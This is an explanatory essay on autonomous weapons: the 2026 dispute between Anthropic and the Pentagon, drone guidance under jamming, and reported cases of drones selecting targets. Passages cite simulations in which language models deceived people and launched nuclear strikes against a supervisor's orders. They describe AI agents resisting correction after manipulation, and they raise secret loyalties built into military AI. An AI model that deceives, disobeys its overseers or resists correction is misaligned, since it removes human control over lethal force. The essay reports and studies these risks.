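If a drone could identify tanks, civilians and surrendering soldiers as well as the best human soldier, even against decoys, the argument from judgement would be much weaker. A commander could rely on the drone roughly as they would on a well-trained unit. A person would still need to judge proportionality, since that takes more than recognising the target.

The responsibility gap would also shrink if the drone were predictable as well as accurate. When a weapon reliably does what its user ordered, the user is the obvious person to blame for an unlawful attack. Accuracy alone would not be enough, since a drone might be right 999 times in 1,000 and still fail in a way nobody could foresee or explain.

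The dignity argument applies even to a weapon that makes no errors, as Human Rights Watch intends. No test result can confirm or refute it, so it will persuade only people who accept its moral premise.

Greater accuracy would strengthen the argument about spread and misuse, because more governments and armed groups would want the weapon, and leaders who expected few mistakes might use force sooner. A drone that can reliably pick out one kind of person in a crowd can spare civilians, but a government could also use it to kill members of an ethnic group. The case for the proposed ban on targeting people would therefore be strong even if the software were excellent, while the limits on attacking military objects near civilians would become harder to defend.

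## The case for testing and securing weapons before giving them autonomy

Some people would accept autonomous weapons in principle but oppose fielding them with today's technology. They want an army to show first that the software works under combat conditions and that an enemy can't easily take it over. Many AI researchers and some AI companies hold this view, and government auditors and weapons testers have come to it from experience. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2018 that testers had routinely found serious security flaws in weapons under development.

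Unlike the argument from dignity, this objection would disappear if the evidence were good enough. The evidence has to cover both reliability and security, because a drone could mistake a tractor for a tank even if no one has hacked it, or receive a tampered update after passing every test.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the view became a national controversy in the United States. Anthropic is an American company whose main product is Claude, a large language model. Such a model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, states that the contract terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance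 of Americans. In autumn 2025 DoD, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

The argument was about future weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), there was no public sign in April 2026 that DoD was using Claude or any other frontier model (the most capable general-purpose AI) inside an autonomous weapon. DoD did use Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and planning, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

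Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too. But he said frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and he would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He also doubted that, without proper oversight, such weapons could match the "critical judgment" of trained troops. Anthropic had offered to work with DoD on reliability, but DoD had not accepted. The statement gave no test results, so an outsider could not tell how far Claude fell short or at which tasks.

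DoD replied mainly that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that Claude was essential to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex".

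Despite its insults, DoD has a good argument, because an elected government, rather than a software supplier, is accountable for a war. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said DoD would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander wants to do that during a missile attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Still, "lawful" is a poor test of whether software works. DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, but the secretary can change the directive and need only notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

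On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply-chain designation, which is meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Michael justified this in a 2 March memo, writing that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

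Anthropic sued in two courts because DoD had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Anthropic had shown that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge left DoD free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that DoD "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

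The designation therefore stands for now, and DoD can keep removing Claude from its systems. In September, officials expected to move all classified work to other models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, supported the request, writing that a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of lethal autonomous weapons (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

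The two rulings dealt with how the government may treat a supplier, not whether Claude could safely run a weapon. But DoD's defence supports Anthropic's original argument. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If these concerns justify distrusting one supplier, they also justify keeping every supplier's model from choosing targets.

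### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with DoD on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which prohibits using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is looser because it allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits DoD from using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

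Because of that condition, the clause may forbid very little. DoD's directive calls for human judgement over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can exercise it by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. The clause has no effect unless some other rule requires a person to control the weapon.

OpenAI also believes that the contract holds DoD to the rules of early 2026, even if DoD later relaxes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* American courts normally take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of the action, and the published extracts contain no clause that freezes the rules. In a 1996 case about savings banks, the Supreme Court read a similar promise to obey "applicable" law as covering later laws. Several national security law specialists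 agreed with Howard and Versweyveld, including Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army. On the published wording, their reading is more convincing than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's technical limits probably matter more than its contract. Its models run only on cloud servers, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearance monitor the work. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board the weapon, which is not quite right, because a distant server could choose a target and send it to a drone while the datalink worked. But OpenAI would at least have a chance of noticing such use. Anthropic's restriction was clearer on paper, but the company could not see what DoD asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the restriction.

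OpenAI and Anthropic were less divided than the contracts suggest. OpenAI told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Soldiers can refuse

AI-safety researchers worry that autonomous weapons could make coups easier, a danger worse than mistakes. A leader planning a coup, like a government that wants to fire on protesters, depends on soldiers who may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, soldiers of the elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Weapons that follow their software would have attacked. If a whole force takes its orders from one network, controlling that network may be enough to take over the force.

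An intruder could try to gain that control without forging an order. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) considers military AI agents, which are systems built on language models that interpret a goal, plan the steps and use other software to carry them out. An enemy who feeds such an agent false intelligence or sensor data can change how it interprets a genuine command. The paper also describes a possible chain reaction among cooperating agents. One compromised agent behaves oddly, and the others respond defensively and resist correction, which makes them look suspicious too, until the commander has lost control of the whole group.

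Insiders could misuse military AI without breaking into it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would let a small group seize power without their cooperation. The group might order the AI to obey one leader, or someone might build in a secret loyalty that tests miss. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei raised a related fear and called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies.

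The AI might also act against everyone's orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. These were role-playing exercises with older models, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would do this. They do show that a model can disobey by attacking as well as by refusing to attack.

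Human refusal is also an unreliable safeguard. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the army attacked without him. Supporters of the humanitarian case for autonomy point out that soldiers also commit atrocities nobody ordered. But a plotter who depends on people cannot be sure who will obey, and that uncertainty probably deters some attempts. A remotely piloted force keeps part of this protection because each drone needs a pilot. The danger grows when a few people can command many weapons through shared software, whether or not each weapon is sophisticated.

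Engineers could try to design the machine to refuse some orders, as Arkin proposed with his ethical governor. The Anthropic case shows how hard it would be to agree on such a design, because DoD's stated fear was that a supplier might make a model refuse orders that DoD considered lawful. A legitimate commander might see a safeguard against rogue commanders as sabotage, so someone with public authority would have to decide which orders the machine rejects. An intruder able to alter the model could also remove this safeguard.

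### The cost of waiting

Hegseth accused Anthropic of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". The accusation was crude, but people can die because of delays. A weapon protects nobody during two years of testing, and the soldier who would have used it may have to go forward in person. The appeals court gave weight to wartime need when it refused in April to suspend the designation. It did not want judges managing how DoD obtains AI "during an active military conflict". American forces were using AI tools against Iran at the time, with people making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, argues that commanders cannot plan around a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s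 Ruling*, 2026).

Rivals may not wait. The first reason OpenAI gave for working with DoD was that adversaries are building AI into their own systems. An army that insists on near-perfect software could lose to one that accepts many errors.

The harm from waiting depends on the weapon. Amodei's limit would not have restricted the terminal guidance that Ukraine uses against jamming, since a person still picks the target. Waiting does more harm in defence against a large drone attack, where human approval may be too slow. Combat also supplies evidence that no test range can, and Ukrainian developers use it to retrain their software. But if an army uses combat near a village to test a weapon that chooses its own targets, the weapon's errors can harm the villagers.

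The argument about rivals also assumes that a weapon fielded in a hurry will stay under its owner's control. Armies sensibly use radios that an enemy can jam, because each jammed drone is a limited loss. But a flaw in software that commands 10,000 drones could make them all fail at once. It would make sense to accept weaker evidence for weapons that fail one at a time than for such a network.

### What would count as proof

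A supporter of this position could accept ordinary testing for a drone with one narrow task, if the tests were hard enough. Testers independent of the maker would run the drone against decoys, jamming, bad weather and civilian traffic, and compare its errors with those of human crews. To be 95% confident that the drone wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, they would need about 3,000 encounters, representative of combat, without an error. They would have to repeat much of this work after a significant software update.

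Even 3,000 encounters without a failure are weak evidence of security, because an intruder looks for the one case that the testers missed. Proving security would require having skilled attackers try to take over the drone, its updates and its command network. The tests would also have to show that one successful break-in cannot spread to the whole fleet, and that operators can regain control or make the weapons safe during an attack.

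General-purpose AI agents need further tests, because they can accept an order and still not do what the commander meant. Sahoo proposes scoring obedience by dividing the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change the commander intended. A score of 1 means full obedience. To pass, a system would need at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. In an invented example, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4. The overall quality of control is the lowest of this score and five other measures, such as how recently the operator and the agent exchanged information. If it falls below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, which would rule out a strike.

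The proposal turns "human control" into a test that a weapon can fail, but Sahoo has not tried it on real weapons, and the thresholds are judgements. An intruder inside the network might also falsify the scores. Fujimoto and Benz think current safety methods cannot guarantee reliable behaviour from frontier models in military use. Researchers are learning to trace how such models reach their outputs, but cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. By this standard, a weapon that recognises one type of radar over open sea might soon qualify for autonomy, while a general-purpose model choosing targets across a battlefield would not.

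## Does jamming make onboard autonomy necessary?

Jamming is a good reason to use software that follows a target a pilot has already chosen. It is a weaker reason to let software choose the target, because armies have several other ways to keep a pilot connected to a drone. The strength of each argument depends on where the link fails, what the drone is attacking and how well the guidance works.

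### The last 500 metres

Pilots often lose the link close to the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, and use larger ones to cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when they come between the diving drone and the operator's antenna, and the signal weakens with distance. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

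Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from a truck. Nobody can steer it for the 20 seconds it needs to reach the truck's position. If the truck is driving at 10 metres a second (36 km/h), it will by then be 200 metres from where the pilot last saw it. A parked truck is easier to hit, but a heading error of 3 degrees would still take the drone 26 metres wide. Without commands, a basic FPV drone may not hold a heading at all, and may crash.

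A poor link also causes misses. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the pilots' difficulties, and in that time the same truck moves 20 to 30 metres. A pilot chasing it from behind has some time to correct the error, but one approaching head-on or from the side has very little. Terminal guidance helps with delay, terrain and inexperience as well as jamming, so jamming alone does not explain its popularity.

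### What the software does on the way

On a long flight, the software locates the drone by matching the ground below to stored satellite images and terrain data. Between matches, it estimates the drone's movement from how the ground shifts in the camera image, and small errors add up until the next match. Ukraine's long-range drones need this kind of navigation to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border. CSIS found that their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, to avoid air defences.

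Fog, snow and darkness can hide landmarks, and ploughed fields look much alike. Drones from the American maker Skydio could at first use visual navigation only below 30 metres, because their cameras picked up too few features from higher up, though the company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Even when navigation works, it only brings a drone to a location, and the target may have moved. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route autonomously when CSIS studied it, but the final approach was mainly manual.

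Near the target, software can mark objects that look like vehicles. CSIS's interviewees said that the range for this had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and 2 km in the best conditions. A Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target even at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Both can be right, because the range depends heavily on the camera. One that spreads a 90-degree view over 640 pixels gives a six-metre truck about four pixels at 500 metres. A zoom lens or a sharper camera puts many more pixels on the target, but costs more.

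In a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which CSIS watched, a pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch to lock on to it. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying. One program tracked the truck in the video and another controlled the drone, while a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) kept correcting the truck's outline. The add-on module cost about $50 to $100.

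The pilot has to lock on before the link fails. Locking on at 500 metres works against a jammer with a range of 250 metres but not one with a range of 2 km. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so pilots struggled to keep the link after launch. Some guidance systems can hold a drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the link returns on the far side, but the pilot can't choose a target unless it does.

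After lock-on, the software steers to keep the target in the right part of the picture and corrects for wind. Drone makers told CSIS that VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. It is worse at hitting a chosen part of the vehicle. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss the thin armour the pilot was aiming for. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards that spot while the link lasts.

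### Simple trackers and trained recognisers

Russia's Molniya ("lightning"), a small fixed-wing attack drone made of cheap materials such as plywood and foam, has one of the simplest forms of guidance. After the operator locks on, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. As CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains, the software cannot distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor. *"Molniya" with AI* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, calls it "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence".

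Such trackers are cheap and need little computing power, but they lose targets easily. According to FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, modules that cost $100 or less usually follow contrast alone, so an obstacle, a cluttered background or a sharp turn can break the lock. FLIR, a camera maker, has a reason to stress this weakness because it is promoting a more elaborate system. But the weakness follows from the method, since a green truck that drives under green trees no longer contrasts with its background.

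A recogniser is software trained on labelled pictures to identify objects such as trucks. If a truck disappears behind a barn, the software can look for a truck on the other side. ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on, sorts objects into types that include tanks, trucks, infantry and civilian cars, and its maker told CSIS that it locks on from 1 km away. Recognisers need more computing power and suitable training pictures, and they can misclassify objects.

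Recognisers also make it easier to remove the pilot from the choice of target. Somebody has to point a simple tracker at a target, but software that can find a truck again after it passes behind a barn can also find a truck that nobody has pointed out. An army that buys recognisers only to get a steadier lock therefore also acquires much of what it would need for an autonomous weapon.

Russia has fielded the simple version in far larger numbers. CSIS puts the Molniya's original price at about $300, rising to about $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link. The Lancet, Russia's better-known loitering munition, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 twin-engine Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

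By mid-2026 the whole Molniya family was flying in much greater numbers. Kabachynskyi, in *A Russian Drone That Takes Off Every Minute Along Ukraine’s Front*, reports that Ukrainian forces were shooting down up to 24,000 a month. Soldiers who fight the drones thought Russia might be launching 50,000 a month, at $300 to $400 each. Militarnyi's *Lightning 13* gives a higher price for the Molniya-2, up to $1,600. The launch figures for the two years are not directly comparable because the earlier one covers a single model and the later one is partly an estimate.

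CSIS says that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic guidance, which makes jamming largely ineffective once the operator has locked on to a target. But Kabachynskyi reports that jamming and other electronic warfare still stop a significant percentage of them. The jammers probably reach many of the drones before the operator has found a target. Basic guidance gets a drone through the last few hundred metres of jamming, but it helps much less during the kilometres before that.

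### How much guidance improves the odds

CSIS reported in early 2025 that autonomous navigation, which in its usage includes terminal guidance, raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Taking the middle of each range, an army needs on average about 7 drones per hit without guidance and about 1.3 with it. The saving is larger still for a commander who wants to be fairly sure of hitting a particular target, if each drone's chance is independent of the others:

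| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (typical pilot, no guidance) | 6.7 | 15 |
| 40% (highly skilled pilot, no guidance) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% (with guidance) | 1.3 | 2 |

The figures for guidance come from interviews. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and at drone companies, some of which sell guidance systems, agreed that the figures were correct, but CSIS did not publish a count of launches and hits. It is unclear whether the 75% includes drones that crashed or lost their link before anyone could lock on. If it excludes them, part of the improvement comes from leaving out failed flights.

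CSIS says in its summary that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, although a rise from 15% to 75%, based on its percentages, would be fivefold. For a highly skilled pilot, who hits 30–50% of the time unaided, the gain is closer to double. Only a few months after CSIS published, the Ukrainian developer who complained about FPV cameras called the technology "raw" and its results on front-line drones mediocre. He had been testing guided drones for almost two years, so 75% was probably a good result at the time and not a typical one.

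Newer claims are no better documented. In *AI-based precision targeting assistance*, the Ukrainian firm Abto Software advertises a success rate of 80–90% when the pilot hands over control at 300 to 500 metres. This marketing figure covers only the part of the flight in which the module works. In a Reuters interview relayed by The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away. "Without additional guidance we wouldn't have reached it," he said. His account is believable, but a hit rate can't be calculated from one success.

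But even a modest improvement would justify the cost of guidance. Suppose a plain drone costs $400 and guidance adds $100. If 15% of plain drones hit their targets, each hit costs about $2,700. Guidance pays for itself if it raises the hit rate to 19%, and at 75% each hit costs about $670. Armies therefore have good reason to buy the modules even if the published figures are much too high.

### From the Lancet to interceptors

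Russia began using computer vision on the Lancet in the second half of 2023. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Western experts began to doubt how automated the weapon was, and those doubts have lasted. A Lancet operator has described a feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a later strike on a fast naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked more like manual steering.

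Ukraine demonstrated its own drones with computer vision in March 2024. That summer the head of a Ukrainian manufacturer blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reported that neither side was using AI drones at scale and called talk of an immediate revolution premature. It found that guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The problems were mainly with small quadcopters, which struggled to get within range of a target and to follow a moving one.

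The assessment soon went out of date. The journalist David Axe dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance on FPV drones to 2025 (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026). If he and the Institute are both right, most of the change came in the second half of that year. Russia was also automating drone guidance. In October 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported intercepted video of fixed-wing drones such as the Molniya locking on automatically (Kohanets, *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*).

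In spring 2026 Ukraine began to send large numbers of guided fixed-wing drones against supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front. One of the main models is the Hornet, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, or about 110 a day, and that most strikes used AI guidance and targeting. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026), Ukrainian units launch hundreds of mid-range drones of all types every day, many of them with AI, and the defence ministry hopes to buy 100,000 for 2027.

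Russia has put comparable guidance on its long-range Geran drones and, since July 2026, on the $10,000 Gerbera, which it first built as a decoy. On the Geran, the operator picks out a truck or locomotive when the drone is about 1 km away, and the software flies the rest of the attack. The Gerbera uses the same standard parts and should work the same way.

Ukraine has also put AI on interceptors. According to Fedorov, as reported on the blog of the aviation company MiGFlug, the operator watches a screen fed by radar, picks an incoming Shahed (the Iranian drone the Geran is based on) and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed without a pilot, recognises it, locks on and homes in, and the operator can cancel at any time. Ukraine reported shooting down or jamming a record 84% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian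 jet Shahed drones* (2026). That figure includes drones stopped by jamming, so it does not show how well the AI worked.

The numbers clearly show that armies now use guidance widely, but they are weaker evidence of how much it achieves. Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones accounted for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that total includes drones that people flew by hand for the whole flight.

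### Cables, radios, relays and satellites

An army can also beat jamming by giving the pilot a better link. The most successful method is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable as light, so a radio jammer can't block them. The Atlantic Council says these drones have a range of over 30 km and helped make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk unsustainable. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

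Russia developed cable-guided drones while the Lancet's lock-on was failing, probably to avoid waiting for computer vision to improve. Ukraine followed, and has kept buying cables even though it now has working AI guidance. *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by the National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. This suggests that jamming is still a problem for short-range drones with AI guidance, although Axe writes that such guidance has largely solved it.

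Cables also have drawbacks. The military analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the spool makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down. Ukrainian soldiers complained of limited range and long preparation. The spool's weight also reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions longer cables of 50 km, but no cable will reach a convoy 200 km away.

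Fibre-optic drones are also in short supply. Ukraine's army received 374,000 of them through central contracts in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 92% of that number again, or more than 85,000 a month, despite sharp rises in component prices (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026)). But Ukraine builds millions of FPV drones a year, and in January an officer of the National Guard's Khartiia unit said that direct state supply met at most about a third of units' demand for fibre-optic drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Units without enough fibre-optic drones still have to use onboard guidance or accept more misses.

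Better radios are another option. A radio that keeps changing frequency is harder to jam than one on a fixed frequency. Skydio learned this when its older drones, which used fixed frequencies, failed in Ukraine and damaged its reputation there. The company built a more resistant model after more than 30 visits to the country. An expensive radio makes more sense on a reusable reconnaissance drone than on a single-use $400 drone.

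Drones and bombs that rely on satellite navigation can use receivers that better resist jamming. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026), Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit modernised satellite equipment, not AI. This solution suits targets with known coordinates, such as bridges or barracks.

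A relay drone can extend the pilot's range by passing signals over a hill, but units don't always have one in the right place and the enemy can shoot it down. A satellite link reaches much further. Russia put a Starlink terminal on a reconnaissance version of the Molniya, and 19FortyFive reports that this allowed operators to keep control even under heavy jamming. The terminal makes a cheap drone much more expensive, and the army comes to depend on a network that can fail, as Ukraine's air defences found during Starlink disruptions in October 2026 (Euronews, *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*, 2026).

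No single alternative covers every mission. Cables work well at short range, and hardened navigation works against fixed targets. Moving targets far behind the front are the hardest case, because the pilot needs a long-distance link at least until lock-on.

### What jamming justifies

In the truck example, the pilot has chosen the target and checked the road around it before the link fails, so jamming is enough reason to let a semi-autonomous weapon steer itself the rest of the way.

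This can leave the pilot unable to call off the attack. If the link fails at lock-on, a drone flying at 25 metres a second will fly for 20 seconds from 500 metres, or 40 seconds from 1 km, with nobody able to stop it. ZIR's maker says that its system can operate autonomously from as far as 3 km, a two-minute flight at that speed. Locking on from further away defeats a jammer with a longer range, but it also gives a bus more time to pull up beside the targeted truck. Commanders could reasonably allow long lock-on distances over an empty road and only short ones near a village.

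The operator's choice of target may be unlawful, as with Russia's cable-guided drones. Ukraine's military intelligence says that Russia has told its drone units to attack fuel stations and civilian vehicles, including buses, and that the guided Gerbera is among the weapons intended for these attacks.

The argument changes when the link fails before the pilot has seen a target. This matters little for a refinery or a bridge, because a planner can choose the target before launch and the drone can reach it by image-based navigation. If the target is a vehicle within about 30 km, the army can control the drone through a cable. If the vehicle is further away, the army can use a relay or satellite link to guide the drone to the lock-on point. If that link fails too, the drone has to give up the attack or search for a target by itself.

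In that last situation, jamming does become an argument for letting software choose targets. That situation may not be rare, now that Ukraine sends hundreds of drones a day against Russian supply lines. Ukraine's defence ministry says an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where onboard systems "take over navigation and targeting", according to Euromaidan Press (2026). That could mean the drone follows a truck that the operator marks, or that it finds one itself. Russia has probably gone further with its V2U drone. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that a drone out of contact with its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, killing three civilians.

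Jamming alone does not force an army to let software search for targets. The army must also want to hit moving vehicles far behind the front, lack a link that survives jamming, and prefer a software search to a wasted drone. That preference depends on how many wrong targets the army will accept, which jamming does not determine. A drone that costs $400, or even $10,000, is cheap enough to waste. A caption in the Norwegian trade press article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described full autonomy as possibly feasible but hardly desirable, even on military grounds, and noted that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand as far as the target.

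### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a trial in which the same crews fly drones controlled by plain radio, radio with onboard guidance, cable and satellite link against the same targets and jammers. The trial would have to count every launch, including drones that never got near a target, and record hits on the wrong object separately. With 100 launches of each type of drone, the hit rates would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Moving and parked targets would need separate counts.

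Ukraine could answer part of the question from its own records. It awards units points for verified destruction of Russian targets, so it has evidence of many successful strikes. Launch logs could show which flights failed and where links broke.

The case that jamming makes autonomous weapons necessary depends on how often crews lose the link before they can mark a target when attacking moving vehicles that no cable can reach. If that happens on one flight in twenty, improving the links and accepting a few lost drones would be a better answer than letting software choose targets. If it happens on half of flights even with satellite links and relays, jamming would be a serious military reason for autonomous weapons, and the decision would depend on whether their software could be trusted to choose targets.

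## Have drones already chosen their own targets?

Drones have probably chosen their own targets, but no public case proves it beyond reasonable dispute. Radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy have been able to pick their own targets for decades. The open question is whether drones have used cameras and trained software to find and attack targets that nobody had marked. Reports of this have come from Libya, eastern Ukraine, Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv. The evidence ranges from two ambiguous sentences in a UN report to computers that investigators recovered from wreckage.

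### What would count as proof

A strong case that a drone chose its own target would show that it had no working link to its operator, that its software could search for targets, and that it did something a preset route cannot explain.

Each of these facts alone can be explained without the drone having chosen its own target. A drone without a link may be flying to stored coordinates by comparing the ground with satellite images. Software that recognises trucks may only keep the drone locked on a truck the pilot has marked. A drone that turns aside to hit a bus may have a pilot who saw the bus. The facts must also concern the same drone on the same flight, and most of the reported cases don't meet this condition.

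Radio silence is fairly good evidence that nobody is steering a drone by video, because the pilot would need the drone to transmit its picture. The exception is a drone that sends its video through a fibre-optic cable. It emits no radio signal and needs no antenna, but its wreckage should include a cable spool.

### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported case came from a UN panel investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021, the panel reported that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar and their convoys as they retreated in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with several rotors. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability.

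The panel did not establish that a robot had killed people on its own, although many news reports interpreted its account that way. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or describe an attack in which the operator had no link to the drone. It also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the troops, which could mean that people were steering the weapons. The panel's task was to find out who had brought weapons into Libya, and for that purpose it hardly mattered who or what had selected the targets.

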